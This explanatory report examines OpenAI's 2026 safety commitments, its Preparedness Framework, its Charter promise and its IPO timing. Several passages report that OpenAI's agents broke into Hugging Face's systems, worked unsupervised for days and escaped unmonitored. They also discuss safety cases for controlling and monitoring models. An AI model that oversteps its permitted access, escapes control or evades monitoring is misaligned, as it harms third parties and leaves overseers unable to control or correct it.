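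Brockman's strategy also gives OpenAI a possible commercial reason to want limits. If every company had to stop at the same level of capability, their models would be about equally good, and Brockman expects computing power to decide the winner in that situation. A company with more chips than its rivals might like such a rule even if it didn't care about safety. This doesn't show that Altman and Brockman proposed limits for that reason, since people can believe in a rule that happens to benefit them.

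### A model rated "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two risk levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one rated Critical could open new ones. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity, and it launched the model two days later.

Given the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and to GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday work that costs a quarter as much per token.

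A lot now depends on the safeguards, because a criminal who got around them would have a very capable and fairly cheap tool. OpenAI increased the harm other people could suffer if its safeguards failed when it released these models, and it would have avoided much of that risk by waiting.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI has also accepted delays for the sake of caution. In August it put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release and kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Many research projects connected with Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI paused work again in September, and Altman and Brockman later cited that pause as proof that the company was willing to accept a competitive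 disadvantage.

The August pause was substantial: it lasted two weeks, nearly a fifth of the 75 days between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI could be giving up more by holding its largest run, depending on how long the hold lasts.

Brockman said at DealBook that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also told a quarter of the engineers working on its production systems to pause work on new features and concentrate on safety, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. InternetUA dates the breach to August, but it must have happened by July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused it.

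InternetUA does not report how long the reassignment lasted, so it is hard to estimate how much work the group lost. Moving a quarter of a group for four weeks loses as much work as stopping the whole group for one week. If the move lasted six months, the loss would be about six and a half weeks of the whole group's work. These engineers had been building product features, so their absence probably delayed ChatGPT's next improvements more than OpenAI's next model.

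Altman's promises go further than any of these measures. He told Fortune in September that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it will do what they intend. He also said OpenAI must be willing to pause or hold a model back. OpenAI has kept back a model stronger than Astra, the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. It may have done so out of restraint, but companies also hold models back because they are unfinished, too expensive to run or more valuable for internal research.

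The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. If the Financial Times report is right, OpenAI disbanded the team in the same month it disclosed its worst accident.

### Publishing its own failures

Hugging Face detected and contained the agent that had broken into its systems, and announced the breach. About a week later OpenAI reported that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, so the disclosure alone does little to prove that OpenAI cared about more than its image. But in August OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI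 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company interested only in its image would probably not have volunteered that.

In September, while Lehane was asking Congress to create a duty to notify the victims of such breaches, OpenAI had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball told Axios, "My preferred policy is to have one. Right now we don't have one." On the day of the DealBook session, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers how it contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and discloses incidents.

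### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race without enough time for safety. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

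Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such help. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Anthropic's models compete closely with OpenAI's. Anthropic may well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, if nobody has built it already.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, no rival can now reach it first, and the Charter's promise expired without OpenAI ever having to keep it. Altman told Fortune that people can get too hung up on whether AI has met one definition or another. That is sensible advice in general, but the promise depends on how AGI is defined.

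If OpenAI hasn't reached AGI, someone has to judge whether Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The Charter doesn't assign that decision to anyone, so in practice it falls to OpenAI, which would have to give up its business if it decided that Anthropic was both. At DealBook, Altman said he did not know whether Anthropic's development was safe. Two equally advanced companies could also each conclude that the other isn't ahead, and then neither would step aside.

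Alongside its promise of restraint, the Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AI affects society. OpenAI can therefore cite the Charter to justify competing until it believes the conditions for stopping have been met.

In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which doesn't mention stepping aside for another project, according to a report on the Vietnamese site index.vn. But OpenAI's website still carried the Charter in June, and the company is obligated to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep to it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general made its new for-profit company adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). A lawyer in the Delaware office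 called this one of the key concessions.

Not For Private Gain, which had criticised the original restructuring plan, notes that the promise to stop and assist is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to appear to be legally binding. The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI ignored the Charter, but they would struggle to prove a breach of a promise qualified by the words "typical" and "might".

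They also obtained a stronger safeguard. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that partly controls the company, can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. But when OpenAI restructured, almost all the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards. The foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the foundation favour speed.

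### What OpenAI may do if a rival is careless

One provision of the Preparedness Framework is nearly the opposite of the Charter's approach. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, presumably in comparison with the rival's.

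These conditions are stricter than critics of the provision sometimes suggest, but they still leave OpenAI a lot of room to weaken its safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's score 80, and a careless rival releases a model that scores 40. OpenAI could drop to 50 and still be more protective than the rival, and a third company with the same rule could do the same. The public would then face three weakly protected models instead of one.

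OpenAI could probably argue that its own adjustment hardly increased the overall risk, because criminals who already have access to the rival's model gain little from a second one that is slightly better protected. This argument applies only to misuse, since a model that escapes its developer's control adds to the danger regardless of what other companies have released. The Hugging Face breach was an accident of this kind, so a rival's carelessness would not have justified weaker protection for that model.

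OpenAI's own rulebook has a provision that allows the company, within limits, to make its safety depend on what its rivals do. In September, Altman said that no company should do this, according to Constantin (2026) in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*. He was speaking at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. OpenAI does not appear to have used the provision, and doing so would require a public announcement.

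The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still seems to be in force. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, but it linked to the 2025 version when it rated Astra two weeks later. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to show how its practices meet new legal requirements, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

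Critics also question how strictly OpenAI follows the framework. In February, safety experts accused the company of failing to add required protections against misalignment when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Fortune (2026) revisited the dispute in July because the models in the Hugging Face breach had reportedly worked independently for days. OpenAI also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

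*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", in part because OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. Later events partly supported this criticism, since the company started rewriting its rules only when it had a model that might be Critical. The framework does require safeguards during the development of such a model, but it also lets the company's leaders approve or reject their safety advisers' recommendations, with a board committee overseeing them.

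### Hypocrisy or recklessness?

Critics make two complaints, and the more common one is hypocrisy. When Altman wrote on 30 November that AI was progressing too fast, Landymore compared the news to a headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and wished someone could do something about it.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, made the more serious complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Axios reported. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but he also believed Anthropic was trying its best. Coxon's complaint could hold even if everyone involved is sincere, because a chief executive can mean a warning and still take a risk that he has no right to take.

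Warnings like Altman's carry legal risk, because a plaintiff could quote them in court after an accident. This risk also gives executives a reason to keep quiet about dangers the public would want to know about.

The usual answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that a company can want a rule for everyone and still compete until there is one. A factory owner might support a law against dumping waste in a river but keep dumping until it passes, because if only one factory installed filters, it would go out of business and do little for the river. Likewise, the two companies in the earlier example would each gladly sign an enforceable agreement, but without one, each does better by hurrying.

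This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but Coxon's complaint less well. In that example, a company that fears disaster enough does better to be careful whatever its rival does. Anyone who really believes that superintelligence could end human control over the future should fear it that much. Racing then makes sense only if one more racer adds hardly any danger, for instance because a rival's haste has already made the risk about as large as it will get. Altman would need to defend that assumption, and the breaches by OpenAI's own agents count against it.

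Altman has another reason for competing. In July 2025 he said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would, and the future of AI might slip away from those who cared most about its effects on society (Fortune, 2025). This argument works only if OpenAI is more careful than the companies that would take the lead in its place. Since Altman doesn't know how safe Anthropic is, he would have trouble showing that OpenAI is more careful, though he might still be right about other rivals.

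The need to compete also doesn't explain everything OpenAI has done. A company that wants a rule for everyone has no reason to oppose one when a legislature proposes it, yet Alex Bores, the New York legislator, has accused OpenAI of opposing audit requirements in several states. OpenAI might have had good objections to particular bills, since a patchwork of state laws can be badly written. But of everything OpenAI has been criticized for, this is the hardest to reconcile with Altman's words, because a law that also bound its rivals would have put it at little competitive disadvantage.

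### Do defenders need stronger models?

Brockman offered a different justification at DealBook. InternetUA reports that he said attackers already use advanced AI, so the people who protect computer systems need access to the most capable models too. If OpenAI stopped and other developers did not, defenders who rely on OpenAI could fall behind attackers who use other developers' models.

This is a reason to give defenders strong models, perhaps with early access, but less clearly a reason to sell the same models to every paying customer a few days later. According to Willison, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Few organisations can find and repair the weaknesses in their systems that quickly. The safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra also restrict some of the vulnerability research that defenders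 do, which makes the model general customers get less useful for the purpose Brockman gave.

The argument also has no obvious stopping point, because attackers have reason to want each stronger model, and defenders then need the next one. Brockman may be right that defenders would suffer if OpenAI alone stopped, but an agreement that bound every developer would also slow the development of attackers' tools. His argument is therefore strongest against a pause by one company, but he and Altman have not proposed one.

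### Which acts would show that OpenAI means it?

OpenAI's statements can't settle whether it is sincere, because an insincere company would say the same things. An act is better evidence if it requires a company to give up more than it could gain by looking responsible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for safety is worth 10 to any company, and that a sincere company also values the safety itself at 20. Both kinds of company would make a sacrifice of 5, but only the sincere one would make a sacrifice of 25. Neither would make a sacrifice of 40, so refusing a very large sacrifice doesn't prove that a company is insincere.

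A reputation for safety is worth more after a serious accident, when customers and governments want reassurance. Its value might rise from 10 to 30, and then even an insincere company would gain from an act that costs 25. Most of OpenAI's costly acts came within weeks of the Hugging Face breach or another escape, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than the same acts would have been in the spring.

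| Act | Cost to OpenAI | Has it happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing accidents | Embarrassment, and evidence for plaintiffs | Yes, in July, after Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| Pausing training | Lost time against rivals | Yes, in August and September, after accidents |
| Moving engineers to safety work | Delayed products | Yes, a quarter of production engineers, for an unreported time |
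| Delaying a model without an accident to prompt it | Lost time and customers | No clear case |
| Supporting binding audits | Less freedom, though rivals lose it too | Partly, after opposing some state proposals |
| Removing the provision about careless rivals | Less room to respond to them | Not announced |
| Making the Charter's promise legally binding | Possibly the whole business | No, as of the 2025 restructuring |

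OpenAI's decision to postpone its IPO might also belong on the list, if safety was the real reason. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a useful comparison because Amodei says no incident prompted it. If OpenAI similarly delayed training while its models were ahead and nobody was demanding it, that would be much better evidence than another essay.

The rewritten Preparedness Framework is an easier test of whether OpenAI will act on Altman's warning. He said in September that safety should not depend on what rivals do, and OpenAI can write that into its own rules without an agreement, an antitrust exemption or a new law. If the new version keeps the provision about careless rivals, it will contradict Altman's statement.

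## Has OpenAI announced plans to go public?

Yes, OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft filing for an IPO. Five months later, at DealBook, Altman said the company would go public "at some point", Constantin reported. Other OpenAI executives have mentioned 2027, but by early December the company had not announced a target date.

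Altman has given safety as a reason to wait. But OpenAI also had financial reasons, and reports of a delay began before he mentioned safety.

### What a confidential filing commits a company to

The draft is of an S-1, which a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. An S-1 contains audited accounts and describes the company's business, its owners and the main risks to investors. If the company submits a draft confidentially, SEC staff can review it before rivals and journalists read it. Submitting a draft doesn't commit the company to selling shares. It can put the draft aside for a year or withdraw it without saying why.

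Several steps remain before OpenAI's shares could trade. SEC staff send questions about the draft S-1, and the company revises it until they have no more. The company then publishes the S-1, normally at least 15 days before its managers begin the roadshow, a series of meetings with large investors. Banks collect orders during the roadshow. Once the SEC declares the filing effective, the company and its banks set a price, and trading usually starts the next morning. The accounts also have to be recent, so for a listing in spring 2027 OpenAI would normally need audited results for the whole of 2026.

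Paperwork alone doesn't explain OpenAI's wait to go public. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving toward an IPO, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and its shares began trading 171 days later, on 19 November. OpenAI made its announcement a week after Anthropic's, so at the same pace it could have listed in late November.

In an unusually casual statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, OpenAI said of its filing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." The company had not decided when to list. It said this might take a while because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", but did not name them. Filing also gave it the option to go public sooner if that turned out to be best.

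### What OpenAI's executives have said about timing

PYMNTS reported on 10 June that Altman had told employees to expect an IPO within the next year (*OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*, 2026). Later that month, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward 2027. Ma (2026) writes in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that a main consideration was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its IPO and then quickly fallen. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was also holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with OpenAI's latest of $852 billion.

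On 19 August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a staff meeting that the company "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026)). Going public sooner depended on growth holding up (Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026)).

Altman first ruled out a 2026 listing on the record on 11 September, in an interview with Fortune. He said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. When the interviewer pressed him to choose between 2026 and 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026." He said OpenAI still had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could cooperate. Ma adds that Altman made the listing depend on whether the business was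 ready and on "what the moment is like in society with this technology".

Altman did not promise 2027 in that answer, though some headlines suggested he had. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes the same words from Altman as the other reports, and they do not include the claim in its title. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) uses "2027 or later", which is closer to what he said.

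Brockman was more specific, telling a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, in early November that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A company can be ready and still choose to wait. 东方财富网 reported that Altman gave no timetable at DealBook two weeks later.

The narrowest estimate is the first half of 2027, from an early December Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026). The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's fundraising, so this estimate has weaker support than the year itself, which Friar and Brockman have both named. If it is right, it would roughly match what Altman told his staff in June, when he said to expect a listing within a year.

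### Anthropic's IPO and OpenAI's search for money

Anthropic's shares opened on Nasdaq at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed the day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The IPO was the largest ever, passing SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic received only part of the $81.3 billion raised because existing shareholders sold some of the shares.

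Meanwhile, OpenAI was having a harder time raising money privately. By mid-November it had completed a first close of about $11 billion, meaning some investors had committed while the round stayed open for others. It then gave the others more time, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, another summary of the Financial Times report. One financial adviser said no wealthy clients had shown interest, and that getting existing investors to contribute had taken "lots of arm twisting".

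| | Anthropic's IPO | OpenAI's private round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money raised | $81.3 billion, including existing holders' shares | About $11 billion so far |
| Target | Not applicable | $30 billion, later cut to $20 billion |
| Valuation first expected | $2 trillion | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Valuation in the sale | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Company's operating loss last quarter | About $567 million | About $13.5 billion |

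Both companies had to accept lower valuations than they had hoped for, by 25% for Anthropic and 11% for OpenAI. But investors had stronger reasons to doubt OpenAI, which lost more in one quarter than Anthropic has since it was founded. OpenAI's reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion is still almost 50% higher than its valuation in June.

OpenAI's losses also mean it often needs new money. The Information reported that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion this year, according to Faisal's site, Paktechstan. At that rate, $11 billion would last about three months and $20 billion a little over five. OpenAI also raised $122 billion earlier in the year, so it is probably not about to run out, but it can't stay private indefinitely without more private investment on that scale.

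OpenAI's recent sales have given those investors another reason to hesitate. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a goal of about $62.5 billion. Annualised revenue estimates what a company would earn in a year if recent business continued. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' future usage.

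Company insiders blamed the flat revenue on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. The debut can't be the whole explanation, because revenue had already been flat for about seven weeks when OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The insiders also said that customers had not increased their spending, which fits the dates better.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had nearly 100 million paying customers. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. To meet that forecast, annualised revenue would have to rise steadily from $50 billion to about $160 billion by the end of 2027. Two months of flat revenue don't rule that out, but they make it harder to convince investors of the forecast.

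### Was safety the reason for waiting?

Altman's explanation is plausible. In September he was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach and a public resignation over safety, and he was talking to rivals about slowing down. He told Fortune he was happy to delay the IPO to do what was needed for safety. Public shareholders might well have objected to training pauses, and managers preparing an IPO have less time for other work.

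But the plan had already moved to 2027 before he gave this reason. In August, Friar left open an earlier date, and Altman ruled it out in an interview three weeks later. So safety can explain at most why OpenAI ruled out the last few months of 2026, unless it also influenced the August plan. That is possible, because the Hugging Face breach was public by then, but the earlier reports of a delay, in June, were about SpaceX's shares and OpenAI's valuation.

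The later financial trouble and Anthropic's stock market debut don't explain Altman's decision either, because both came after it. Revenue was still growing quickly when he spoke. Estrada reports that Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that annualised revenue had risen 20% from June to July. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, although Kitson attributes the move out of 2026 to Anthropic's flotation. These events may have influenced when in 2027 OpenAI now hopes to list.

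Valuation is an explanation that fits the dates better. Five days after the Fortune interview, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported that investors had offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. A company that believes investors undervalue it by a fifth has a good reason to postpone its largest sale of shares, especially if it can raise enough privately in the meantime. The fit is imperfect, because $1.2 trillion was already more than the $1 trillion Altman had reportedly been holding out for. He would have had to raise his price over the summer, as Anthropic's expected valuation rose.

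The safety and valuation reasons may also have overlapped. OpenAI would have had to describe the Hugging Face breach, and any lawsuits that might follow, to investors in its S-1 while researchers were warning on the news that AI could kill everyone. An executive who cared only about the share price might also have called that an ill-advised moment to go public. Garfinkle accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns.

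The delay is weak evidence that OpenAI is willing to give something up for safety. It postpones OpenAI's access to public investors but doesn't slow any training run. The August and September pauses did slow training, and their purpose was much clearer.

### How a listing could change the pressure to compete

In *The real reason not to IPO*, Albergotti (2026) recalls that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research labs, with no pressure from revenue models or Wall Street analysts. OpenAI lost much of that freedom long before it filed for an IPO, but a listing would change who pressures the company and how often.

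An IPO would give OpenAI access to much more money. Friar told the Associated Press in April that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", which is useful "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". Altman also cited the need for vast amounts of capital when he called an IPO the "most likely path" in 2025. OpenAI could use the money to buy more chips, which would give rivals a reason to buy more too.

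The money from an IPO could also make it easier to slow down. A private company that burns $45 billion a year has to raise money repeatedly, and delaying a model could make the next round harder. After a large IPO, it might not need to raise more for a year or longer. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay only 11 days after its shares began trading. This is a single case, and Anthropic loses far less money than OpenAI, but it shows that a newly listed frontier company can choose to wait.

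Quarterly results have the opposite effect. US public companies have long reported their revenue and profit every three months, and investors compare the figures with analysts' forecasts. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is worth 25 times its annualised revenue. If investors kept to that ratio, each $1 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI gave up for safety would reduce its market value by $25 billion, possibly within minutes of the announcement. A private company can lose as much value, but it finds out only when it next raises money, and by then a model it delayed for safety may be on sale.

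Disclosure would help investors more than it would help rivals trying to judge OpenAI's safety. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI shares fell in October because of a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed. Regular audited figures would make such surprises less likely. Friar said that once a company is public, people check its balance sheet and "the SEC is governing you". But SEC rules mainly cover finances and risks to shareholders. Anthropic would learn what OpenAI spends and earns, but not how thoroughly OpenAI tests a model before training the next one, so most of Altman's "fog of war" would remain.

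OpenAI would differ from most listed companies in who controls it. The 2025 restructuring made it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. If it keeps that right after a listing, investors who dislike a pause can't vote out the board that approved it.

Shareholders could sue more easily after a listing, though. Under Delaware law, shareholders who think the directors of a public benefit corporation have balanced these interests badly need 2% of the shares to sue. At OpenAI's latest valuation, that stake would be worth $25 billion. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Shareholders could use this right whether they think OpenAI neglects the public or neglects profit. A lawsuit over a safety pause would probably fail because of the rule that only the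 mission counts in safety decisions.

Altman told Fortune that this "incredibly complicated structure" exists so that OpenAI can make decisions that aren't obviously good for its business or shareholders. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) describes a Vanity Fair interview, published on 5 October, in which he said that a nonprofit would still govern OpenAI after a listing and that the company would remind prospective shareholders that the mission comes first. He believes that the mission and good returns are compatible, but that the mission wins if they conflict. Asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price fell, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know."

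Vanity Fair recorded the interview on 11 September, the same day Altman spoke to Fortune, so it isn't evidence that he repeated the promise after that week's alarm had passed. The promise was also easy to make while OpenAI had no public shareholders to disappoint. It could still have some effect if OpenAI puts the same warning in its S-1, since investors who buy shares after reading the warning would have less reason to complain later.

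Altman also said that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Revenue did stop growing that autumn, but OpenAI had wanted it to grow, so this didn't test his promise. The nonprofit can protect directors who choose slower growth, but it can't stop the share price from falling as a result. If the price halved, OpenAI would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount for chips, and employees who are partly paid in shares might consider offers from Anthropic.
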